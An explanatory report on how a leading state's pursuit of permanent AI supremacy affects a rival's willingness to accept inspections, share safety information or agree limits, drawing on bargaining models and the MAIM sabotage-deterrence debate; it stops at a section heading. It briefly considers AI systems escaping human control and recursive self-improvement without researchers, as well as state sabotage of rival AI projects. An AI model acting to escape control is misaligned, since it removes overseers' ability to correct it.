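# How the pursuit of permanent technological supremacy affects rivals' willingness to cooperate on safety

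## What permanent supremacy and safety cooperation mean

Governments that compete over a powerful technology may still need each other's help to keep it from causing a disaster. The United States and China are in that position with artificial intelligence (AI). Both want to lead in it, and officials in both countries have acknowledged that it brings serious risks. In this report, the leader is the state that is ahead or expects to be, and the rival is the state that fears falling behind it. The question is whether the rival becomes less willing to let inspectors in, share what it knows about dangers, or accept limits on what it builds because the leader seeks an advantage that nobody will ever be able to challenge.

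Scholars of international politics disagree about how the pursuit of permanent technological supremacy affects rivals' willingness to cooperate on safety, partly because it gives rivals reasons both to cooperate and to refuse. A government that expects to be at another's mercy in ten years has good reason to hide its work and race, but also to settle now, while it still has something to trade. AI has no close historical precedent, so much of the argument relies on analogy with nuclear weapons. Outsiders also cannot see what a government privately intends, so people on every side quote official statements, which vary more than those quotations suggest.

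### Lead, dominance and permanent supremacy

A lead is an advantage at a given moment, such as more computing power, better models or a head start of some months. Leads often shrink or close. Dominance is a relationship in which other countries have to adapt to the dominant state's products, standards or armed forces, and a country can lead without having that power. Permanent supremacy is a technological lead whose holder intends that no rival will ever be able to challenge it. A country can dominate others for a decade without planning to stop them from catching up.

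In the September 2022 speech *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's national security adviser dropped a long-standing rule for American export controls. Sullivan called the old rule a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to "stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies that many others depend on, such as logic and memory chips. He did not say how long the lead should last, but the new policy no longer limited the size of the lead the United States sought. Chinese chipmakers could previously advance as long as American ones advanced too, whereas any Chinese progress that Washington could have prevented now counts as a loss.

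The Trump administration changed the term to "dominance". A White House order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Six months later, in the opening quotation of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Aiming to maintain dominance that nobody challenges amounts to seeking permanent supremacy.

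That sentence, though, comes from the president's epigraph and is about technology in general, with AI as one example. The plan's introduction uses the plainer phrase "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and explains victory in largely commercial terms, on the grounds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The stated benefits of winning also differ between versions of the text. The version that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints has "broad economic and military benefits", while the White House website has "broad economic and security benefits".

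In 2026 the American wording became more specific to AI and more explicit about time. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, commits the administration to "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is the closest an official American text has come to declaring permanent supremacy in AI. "Enduring" is weaker than "permanent", but the commitment is specific to AI, covers every adversary, and appears in an instruction to the military and intelligence agencies.

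Two months later, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) called for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in military AI. The weaker wording for AI probably does not mean a weaker goal, because the same page groups all these fields under "U.S. dominance", and superiority is harder to promise in a field that the strategy describes as rapidly evolving. The administration has not withdrawn the 2025 plan either. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that agencies had made progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations by late August.

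China's declared aim is to become first in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, according to the translation in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The plan also includes "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" and building a "first-mover advantage", but it does not describe a lead that others must never challenge. In the same plan, the State Council acknowledged that China was behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips.

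Translation can change how threatening a Chinese statement sounds. Xi Jinping addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. In *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's CSET, Xi explains what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI". In the state newspaper China Daily's version of the same passage (2025), the goal is "to gain a head start and secure a competitive edge in AI". An American official who reads only the first version will be more alarmed than one who reads only the second. Xi also told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and can be an "international public good".

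The main Chinese document of 2026 is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make the country a global leader in AI and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Outside readers disagree about how ambitious it is. The Brussels think tank Bruegel interprets the goal as making China the world's dominant technological power. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasizes spreading AI through the Chinese economy more than advancing the research frontier. Bruegel's phrase is stronger than the wording of the plan, which aims for a leading or co-leading position in more fields. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan are also modest, saying that China should "strive to gain the edge in AI industrial application",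 as quoted in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Why Should the "AI Plus" Initiative Be Fully Implemented?* (2025).

Chinese leaders have said they want to be first, or among the first, while American leaders have said they also want to stay first, unchallenged. But American officials do not take the Chinese wording at face value. Sullivan described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", and the August 2026 strategy attributes to China the goal of "global technological dominance".

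### Three kinds of safety cooperation

"Cooperation on AI safety" covers three separate things, and a rival may accept one while refusing the others.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. (American documents also use the word for testing one's own systems.) Suppose two governments agree not to train AI models above a certain size without safety tests. Inspectors might then visit large data centers, count the chips and examine records of how operators used them. But inspectors who can confirm that a rival is obeying the rules at a data center also learn where the center is, how much computing power it holds and which foreign parts it depends on. That knowledge would help anyone planning sabotage or a tighter embargo. Arms control specialists call this the transparency–security trade-off, meaning that inspection intrusive enough to prove compliance may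 also expose the inspected state to attack or coercion.

Information sharing doesn't require inspectors. If a laboratory found that its model behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, its government might tell the other side so that engineers there could look for the same fault. The risk is smaller than with inspections, but a warning about a model still reveals something about what the model can do and how its makers test it, and a description of a weakness can also serve as instructions for exploiting it. Governments already share this sort of information with their friends. The June 2026 memorandum offers threat intelligence to American AI companies and directs the State Department to plan for sharing findings about foreign AI with allies and partners, but it has no matching provision for rivals.

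Agreed limits are promises not to build or use certain dangerous capabilities. Both governments might, for example, forbid their developers to train models for designing biological weapons. How much the rival gives up depends on the limit. It loses little from a ban on something neither side wants, but a cap on the size of all new models could lock it into second place. A limit that let both sides reach rough parity would be easier for the rival to accept and harder for the leader.

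A government that wants superiority may still want some limits. In the August 2026 strategy, the White House accepts "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas, arguing that it can deny competitors an advantage and save American resources for higher priorities. Its examples are the long-standing bans on chemical and biological weapons and on weapons of mass destruction in space. AI is not among them, although the strategy directs officials to keep assessing where restraint over emerging technologies would serve American interests. A rival might find this open self-interest reassuring, since a promise is easier to believe when it serves the side making it, but might also wonder whether the restraint would last if those interests changed.

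### Why strength makes promises harder to believe

Three ideas from the study of international conflict recur in the debate. The oldest is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, even if neither wants a fight. If the United States builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own computer networks, the same system could find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and officials in Beijing cannot tell from outside which use Washington intends. They then build their own system, and Washington faces the same uncertainty.

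The pursuit of permanent supremacy does not fit this idea well. In the textbook case, both states want only to be safe, and each mistakenly fears the other. If the leader intends to prevent anyone from ever being able to challenge it, the rival is right to be afraid, and better communication will not remove that fear.

A commitment problem arises when two sides fail to reach a deal they both prefer because one can't be trusted to keep it after growing stronger. Suppose the leader offers to share the benefits of advanced AI and to leave the rival's government alone, in return for inspections now. Even if the offer is sincere, nothing will force the leader to honor it if the leader is far stronger in ten years, and the officials who made it may have left office. Foreseeing this, the rival may refuse the deal. It may even turn to preventive action, meaning war, sabotage or another drastic step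 taken now because it expects the balance of power to worsen. Political scientists have built a formal bargaining model on this logic.

How much a rival fears another state's lead in AI depends on what that lead could do. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to get its way against all others and to keep that position indefinitely. An ordinary lead in AI, even a long one, may fall well short of that if the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The White House argues in its August strategy that an attacker would have to defeat American submarines, land-based missiles and bombers together, and that "No single breakthrough defeats all three." Chinese officials can reason the same way about their own arsenal if they trust it to survive an attack. If they come to think that AI could find their submarines or disable their command systems, they will see the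 same American lead as much more threatening.

### Actual lead, private aim and public declaration

A rival has reason to respond differently to a state's actual lead, its private aim and its public declaration, but people who argue about the effects of "seeking supremacy" often treat the three as the same.

A rival's cautious military planners start with the actual lead, because that is what they would face in a crisis. Outsiders can observe part of it, such as chips, data centers and released models, and guess at the rest. Because intentions can change faster than arsenals, a large lead can worry a rival even when the leader is friendly and says nothing provocative.

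The private aim indicates what the leader would do with a lead, and it is the hardest of the three for a rival to know. The June 2026 memorandum, for example, orders a classified annex, so foreign governments can read the stated purpose but not all the instructions. Aims can also be milder than slogans, or at least more mixed. In a retrospective interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan described the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition" through diplomacy. Nobody could have inferred the plan to manage competition from the 2022 sentence about chips. A rival would also be right to discount an official's later account of their own restraint.

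Declarations are easy to make and have many audiences. A president who promises dominance may be talking mainly to voters, companies or Congress. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compared the American and Chinese plans of July 2025 and found that their rhetoric was opposed but their policies were similar. The United States promised dominance and China offered a multilateral alternative to American hegemony, yet both governments were speeding up adoption at home, promoting exports and treating safety as secondary to growth. A rival who judged only by the language would overestimate how much the two governments' policies differ.

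Declarations still have effects. Officials learn from them what their superiors will reward, governments find them embarrassing to withdraw, and hardliners abroad can use them as arguments. After Sullivan's speech and the 2022 National Security Strategy, Lamb (2022), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, accused Washington of an "ideological Cold War mentality". Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai responded more calmly to the June 2026 documents. They looked at what the US government was building and concluded that it was working AI into its military and intelligence systems step by step. Neither commentary reveals what China's leaders think, but they show two quite different ways of interpreting the United States.

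How the leader can improve the prospects for cooperation depends on which of these the rival is reacting to. If it is mostly the declaration, the leader could help by changing its language, which would mean giving up almost nothing. If it is the private aim, the leader would have to offer assurance, meaning a credible promise not to use its strength against a state that cooperates. If it is the lead itself, softer language and sincere intentions will not be enough.

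### Four views

Some scholars hold that seeking permanent supremacy drives rivals away from safety agreements, because a state that expects to be permanently weaker has strong reason to hide, race or strike before it is too late. Hegemonic stability theory, which holds that one dominant state best supplies international order and shared rules, implies instead that a leader with a secure lead can write the safety rules, pay to enforce them and leave rivals little to gain by holding out. Skeptics of arms control reply that agreements between serious rivals fail whatever the leader's aims, because each side will cheat or refuse inspection when the stakes are high enough. Others think that a leader can keep its lead and still win cooperation if it convincingly assures rivals that they will be safe if they accept limits.

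## The case that seeking supremacy drives rivals away from agreements

The view that seeking permanent supremacy drives rivals away from agreements starts from a puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division should always leave each better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one, and part of his answer was the commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in strength must be before bargaining fails. Powell's condition covers any costly step that secures a share now, so it can apply to a rival that races or sabotages as well as to one that starts a war.

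### When no offer is good enough

Suppose the leader and the rival divide a benefit worth 1 every year, forever. The benefit can be security, markets, influence or anything else they compete over. Both value next year's benefit at δ times this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

If the rival fights now, while it is still fairly strong, it wins the whole stream with probability pH and gets nothing otherwise. The fight destroys a fraction d of the stream, so fighting now is worth pH(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the rival. If it accepts peace instead, the leader pulls ahead, and the rival's chance of winning any later fight drops to pL.

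To keep the peace, the leader has to offer at least what the rival could get by fighting. The most it can hand over this year is everything, which is 1. Its promises about later years have a ceiling. From next year the leader could win a fight with probability 1 − pL, so it will never settle for less than (1 − pL)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), and the rival knows that it would break any promise that left it with less. The rival can count only on what remains of the 10, discounted by δ because it arrives a year later. Bargaining fails when this remainder, plus the 1 on offer today, is worth less to the rival than fighting now. In symbols, it fails when

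(1 − d)(pH − δpL) > 1 − δ + δd

In the table, conflict destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), and the rival has an even chance of winning today (pH = 0.5). The table shows what happens if that chance later falls to 0.4, a loss the rival could tolerate, or to 0.05, which is close to permanent defeat.

| Rival's later chance (pL) | Value of fighting now | Best deal the leader can credibly offer | Deal if the leader keeps all later savings from peace |
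|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 5.68 | 3.88 |
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 1.36 |

If the rival's later chance is 0.4, the two sides can reach a bargain, because the left side of the inequality (0.112) is smaller than the right (0.28). If that chance is 0.05, the left side rises to 0.364 and no credible offer is enough. With these numbers, they can no longer reach a bargain once the rival's later chance falls below about one in six.

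The last column makes the harsher assumption that the leader makes every later offer and concedes only what the rival could win by force. Peace saves the fifth of the prize that a later fight would have destroyed, and a more generous leader could let the rival have that saving. Without it, the term δd drops out of the inequality, and even the mild loss is slightly too large for peace to hold. The rival's expectations of the leader's generosity can therefore decide whether peace holds when the loss is modest, but at 0.05 even the most generous promise the leader could be trusted to keep is not enough.

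The destruction a conflict would cause, by contrast, discourages the rival from fighting. If the rival expects to fall to 0.05, a fight that would destroy more than about 26 percent of the prize is no longer worth starting. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so the model gives little support to the fear that a nuclear-armed state would start an all-out war to avoid second place, even permanently. It gives better support to the fear that such a state would resist in less destructive ways. Powell applies the same reasoning to coups, civil wars and officials who make a policy less efficient to shield it from their political opponents.

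For AI, "conflict" could mean racing, which wastes money and raises the risk of accidents; sabotage, which invites retaliation; or refusing a treaty, which gives up the safety it would have brought. Refusal fits the model least well, because a fight in the model settles the division for good, while a government that turns inspectors away settles nothing and may still fall behind. Refusing helps the rival only if it protects something that keeps the rival strong, such as a hidden arsenal or an AI program that the treaty would have stopped.

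The argument also doesn't apply equally to every kind of safety cooperation. A warning about a faulty model barely changes either side's strength, but a cap on the size of new models might take the rival from pH to pL. Fearon later studied bargaining over assets that are themselves sources of strength; Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia at the time of Munich and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon found that states can make a long series of such concessions without fighting if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession causes a sudden shift, which Powell argues must be fairly large. By this logic, a rival could accept a series of small limits but reject a single limit that would make its inferiority permanent.

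Permanent supremacy also discourages agreements because it takes away the rival's means of punishing the leader for breaking them. Governments often keep promises because the other side can punish them if they don't. Suppose the leader would gain 2 by breaking a promise, and the rival could then impose a loss of 0.5 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, those losses are worth 4.5, more than the gain, so the leader keeps its word. If the rival has become so weak that it can impose a loss of only 0.1 a year, the total is 0.9 and the leader breaks the promise. A rival that expects to recover its strength can threaten to retaliate later, but one that expects never to recover must rely on the leader's goodwill.

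Waiting can also be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried about paying indefinitely for forces large enough to deter the Soviet Union. In a letter that Powell quotes, he wrote that the cost would "either drive us to war" or lead to some kind of dictatorship. He believed deterrence would work, but still wondered whether the country should fight before the cost grew too large. A rival that must spend heavily forever to protect its deterrent from a superior opponent faces a similar choice. But the expense also gives it a reason to accept mutual limits, if the leading state offers them.

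### Where the leader's aims come in

Powell's inequality does not include the leader's intentions. The rival fears the leader's chance of winning a later fight, and that chance is the same whether the leader is kind or ruthless.

A state's aims and declarations matter when they change what its rival expects. Britain made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s while British officials were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, he could not see "any way of accommodating him". Powell concludes from this case that better information can bring war closer when it reveals an opponent whom a state would rather fight than accommodate.

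A declaration of permanent supremacy might have a similar effect on a rival that believed it. After the June 2026 memorandum, a foreign government has less reason to hope that Washington will be content with a modest lead. But a phrase in a document is much weaker evidence of a country's intentions than German troops in Prague were.

If the leader's future strength is what frightens the rival, the leader could trade some of it away, and its aim then matters more directly. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) adds this option to the standard model by letting each offer divide both the territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. It proves that war never occurs in this version, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. By surrendering capabilities today, the rising state limits what it can demand tomorrow, which makes its promise of restraint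 believable.

States have limited their own power to avoid conflict with rivals. In the eighteenth century Choiseul, the French foreign minister, kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke a preventive attack. After the Second World War, France and Germany put coal and steel, which they would have needed to fight each other, under a common authority. This let German industry grow without giving Germany a sudden military advantage. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects a build-up to cause trouble may never begin it, leaving no negotiation for historians to record.

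He also explains why a rising state might not make the trade:

- Some capabilities come in lumps. A country cannot own half of its first nuclear weapon, so the available concession may be too small to satisfy the other side or so large that it leaves the country itself exposed.
- Knowledge and experience are hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because they mostly work together with material things that a state can give up.
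- The same resources often produce both wealth and power. China, he suggests, might not slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbors.
- A rising state that cares mostly about the present may refuse the large concession today that a more patient, declining state needs for its future safety.

Some of these obstacles apply to AI more than others. Nobody can make engineers forget an algorithm, but the algorithm needs chips, and governments can count, move or destroy chips. The overlap between wealth and power looks harder to solve. A data center that helps design medicines can also help find weaknesses in foreign networks, so a leader that gave up enough computing power to reassure its rival might also give up much of the economic benefit.

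A leader determined to remain beyond challenge has ruled out the trade in advance, while one that merely happens to be ahead can still consider it. This is the strongest argument that pursuing permanent supremacy does harm beyond that of the lead itself. The trade would not require parity. In the worked example, the leader could keep the trade possible by leaving the rival a little better than a one-in-six chance. The leader would remain far ahead, but the rival would still have something to bargain with.

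### Build-ups that rivals can and cannot see

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro questioned the standard account from another direction in a 2014 article in *International Organization*. They begin by observing that shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war almost always come from a decision to build weapons, and rarely from uneven economic growth. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates the point with Japan and West Germany, which were catching up with the United States economically in the 1980s. Neither built a matching military, and Washington never treated either as a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but an Iranian bomb would have changed their relationship almost at once.

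Weapons take time to build. If a stronger opponent can see the work, it can strike before they are ready, and a government that foresees this will not start. Fully visible build-ups therefore do not lead to war. War requires uncertainty about what a government is building, which arises because governments that want a large shift in power hide their work. Their opponents may then attack on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, aimed at a nuclear program that did not exist. The political scientist David Lake objected that Bush administration officials were hardly uncertain, since they were convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Perhaps they are better described as confident but unable to check.

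If the theory is right, a leader damages cooperation more by pursuing supremacy secretly than openly. Openness would give the rival a chance to object, threaten or bargain before the balance of power changed. Sharing information could then replace preventive action, even between governments that distrust each other.

But the theory fits AI imperfectly. In Kocher's account the more powerful country does the deterring, whereas the state that fears American supremacy in AI is the weaker one, so its threat to stop the build-up may not frighten anyone. The shift in power may also be hard to see. Kocher was not worried about an American preventive war against China, partly because the shift he could imagine, a Chinese navy able to operate worldwide, would take decades and be easy to see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*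 that AI is different because nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles, and tests of what models can do are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude from the same evidence that they were winning.

### The race as a problem of trust

Several writers have applied this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for an American race to build it first defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. But a Chinese government that understood this would see the American project as a threat to China's existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the Americans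 finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

Chinese spying does not solve this problem for the leader. If Chinese agents can steal the model, the lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realize what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The leader might keep the project secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centers. Or the rival might think it has a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

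Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if war never came. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave engineers little time to work out how to control it. Whoever did control it would also hold overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to defend. Both dangers are reasons for the leading country itself to want an agreement. Katzke and Futerman apply these arguments only to a race to superintelligence, and they think the United States could pursue a general technological advantage over China without entering one.

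They conclude that governments face a problem of trust. In their table of payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a government that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will too, so even quite imperfect inspection could provide enough assurance.

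That reassuring result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a government would hold back only if it thought the other side was at least as likely as not to do the same. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the trust problem would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and end up worse off than if both had held back. A study described in a newsletter from RAND, an American policy research organization, found that the race could take this form, with each country pressing ahead for fear of giving the other a decisive advantage. According to the newsletter, Washington and Beijing could also decide that the dangers outweigh the benefit of being first.

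A leader that says it seeks permanent supremacy comes close to saying that it prefers winning alone to a safe draw. A rival that believes this should race, even if it would prefer mutual restraint, because holding back alone earns it 0 and racing earns it 1. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They think such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

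The same reasoning can lead the leader to race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if Washington does not. If it regards both outcomes as ruin, racing looks safer. Katzke and Futerman use this example to show how a government that cares only about its survival could knowingly endanger everyone. If an agreement's inspections could reduce the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 percent, holding back would become the safer choice.

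Fear of a shared disaster may not make such an agreement more attractive. In the formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not make either player in an AI race more cautious, however severe the expected disaster. The model begins with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike succeeds with probability π, has a fixed cost I, and causes destruction D if it fails. The strike is worth attempting only if the gain is at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With π = 0.8 and I = 1, the required gain rises from 3.75 when D is 10 to 26.25 when D is 100, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less tempting. In the AI race, D drops out of the calculation because the loser keeps almost nothing and cannot retaliate, and because a player who waits does not reduce the risk of disaster when the other will go ahead regardless.

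The two analyses differ on whether one side's restraint can lower the danger. The bleak model is right if the other side will race anyway, because restraint then achieves nothing. But if each side's restraint depends on the other's, and each can check on the other, fear of disaster becomes a reason for restraint again. The bleak model is therefore a poor argument against seeking an agreement, since the purpose of an agreement is to change the model's assumption that the other side will race regardless. The model does explain why general warnings about catastrophe may fail to move a government that is sure its opponent will never stop.

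### Sabotage and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if one great power tried to turn a lead in AI into a monopoly, the others would go much further than refusing to sign an agreement. They would spy on the project, interfere with its training runs, attack it through computer networks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. The paper expects this threat to deter any state from making the attempt. It calls the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

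Rivals can be expected to resort to sabotage because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Yet they see sabotage as a route to cooperation. They argue that governments will not hurry to admit inspectors without a strong reason, and are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. The threat of sabotage provides both the reason and the means. If this is correct, a bid for supremacy could push both sides toward verification, but only while each can still stop the other, because a leader whose projects are safe from attack no longer feels that pressure.

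Researchers at RAND doubt that the threat is credible. Restating objections he made earlier with two RAND colleagues, Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI development depends on a few weak points. The best data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

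This answer is reasonable for today's projects but less so for future ones. Cyber sabotage may become harder as defenses improve, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that only the threat of missiles might then remain. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but a government seeking permanent supremacy has strong reason to ignore that advice.

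The RAND researchers also ask why the threat of sabotage would stop anyone, since a state that halts its program loses roughly what sabotage would have taken from it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even against a state that keeps going. That state has to spend money and effort on protection, and rivals can aim their threats at the most dangerous methods so that it prefers safer ones. This is a more modest claim than the original one, that no power would dare to try.

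Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for striking a rival's AI program, and doubts that intelligence about a foreign program would be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They add that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

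The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is. Everyone notices a blackout, but AI research could shift gradually from assisted to autonomous inside a private company. Rendall and colleagues already describe the role of AI coding agents in building new AI as crucial. If the final stage took only days or weeks, as one critic fears, rivals might learn of it too late, although Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the scheme requires nations to observe one another's progress, and that doing so reliably is harder than its proponents admit. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, preventive attacks happen when such observation is unreliable.

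The most serious RAND objection is that both governments would watch each other with near paranoia, in what Mazarr and his colleagues foresee as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A side that completed its superintelligence before an attack landed might be able to prevent the attack, so both would feel pressure to move early. Powell's work shows how this pressure ruins bargaining. A state that pauses to negotiate in effect gives the other side the advantage of striking first. If conflict destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, and both are patient, negotiations fail once striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

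Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. They say MAIM would reduce the dangers through agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and eventually inspection. They are right that the race creates the danger, but these measures require frightened rivals to cooperate, and the fear that makes the measures necessary also makes them hard to agree on.

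### Sudden and gradual losses

Mazarr's deeper disagreement with the sabotage argument is about speed. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. Under Powell's inequality, a gradual shift in power is less likely to make bargaining fail than a sudden one. In the worked example, bargaining failed when the rival's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in a single year. If it instead falls by 0.05 a year for nine years, the left side of the inequality never rises above 0.076, far below the 0.28 at which bargaining fails. The rival ends up just as weak and gets steadily worse terms along the way, but it never has enough reason to break off bargaining.

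A leader could thus achieve lasting supremacy slowly without driving its rivals away from agreements, but might provoke them if it merely seemed about to achieve supremacy overnight. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents, because countermeasures would be available. They reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

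The rival's expectations therefore matter more than what would actually happen. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reconstructs the sabotage argument, starting with a claim about what China will expect. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. The more certain a rival is of this, the harder it is to reassure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that it is most difficult for the United States to credibly promise restraint when adversaries are very confident that it will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. The prospects are much better when adversaries are unsure.

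## The case that a dominant state makes safety cooperation possible

Someone has to write safety rules, pay the inspectors and punish cheats, and no world government exists to do it. Some scholars and AI executives therefore want a dominant state to take on the job. Hegemonic stability theory grew out of the idea that such a state supplies order because it gains so much from having order. Several American writers on AI want their country to win a commanding lead and then offer China terms. Others argue that a comfortable lead lets the leader slow down and take care, which requires nothing of the rival.

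### Order as something one state can supply

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilizing the world economy. Britain had once done so by keeping its markets open in bad times and lending freely in a panic, but it could no longer afford to, and the United States had the money but was unwilling. Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good, which benefits countries whether or not they help pay for it. Small countries tend to wait for someone else to pay, but a country that gains more than the whole cost will pay alone.

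Robert Gilpin gives a harsher version of this argument in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the strongest state, usually the winner of the last great war, sets rules that suit itself and makes other states obey them and share the cost. Weaker states may still prefer this to disorder.

Under Kindleberger's version, a state dominant in AI would share safety information generously, while under Gilpin's it would impose limits and inspections that bind others more tightly than itself. A good test for dangerous behavior in AI models is close to Kindleberger's public good, because the leader can pay for it alone and every laboratory in the world can use it. Limits on dangerous models, however, depend on other countries' compliance. If one badly built model could cause a disaster everywhere, the world is only about as safe as its least careful developer, and American spending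 can't make up for a foreign laboratory that skips its tests. The leader then has to make others obey through Gilpin's methods, such as sanctions and withholding chips.

Both versions assume that states cannot organize themselves without a leader. Snidal (1985) dropped that assumption in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* and showed with simple models that a small group can also supply the good. Suppose a system of safety testing and warnings costs 10 a year. A leader that gains 12 from it will pay for all of it. If the leader later gains only 7 and a second state gains 6, neither will pay the full 10 alone, but both come out ahead by paying 5 each. In a group that small, each also notices at once if the other stops paying. Snidal concluded that cooperation can improve as the dominant state declines, because the other states can no longer leave everything to it and have more say in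 how to divide the benefits. Hovi and Rasch (1986) thought Snidal's defense of this conclusion was unsound, but reached the same conclusion with a different model in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*.

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models. By Snidal's reasoning, a group this small could run a safety system together without either country being supreme, provided each got more out of the system than it put in.

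In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international rules can outlast the dominance that produced them. An international institution is harder to found than to maintain. Once it exists, governments can use it to learn how others are behaving, and those that expect to deal with one another for decades have reason not to cheat. Keohane was writing about the rich market economies after American dominance had faded. These were mostly allies, so his argument is weaker for military rivals. But if it holds for AI, an inspection agency founded under American leadership could keep working after China caught up. The United States would then need supremacy only long enough to found the agency, and would have no safety reason to make it permanent.

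A dominant state may still set unfair rules. John Conybeare argued that the strongest states may have the most to gain from exploiting weaker ones, and Joanne Gowa replied that concern for their reputation could keep them from doing so. A state that expects never to need anyone's goodwill again has less reason to care about its reputation.

### The nuclear non-proliferation regime

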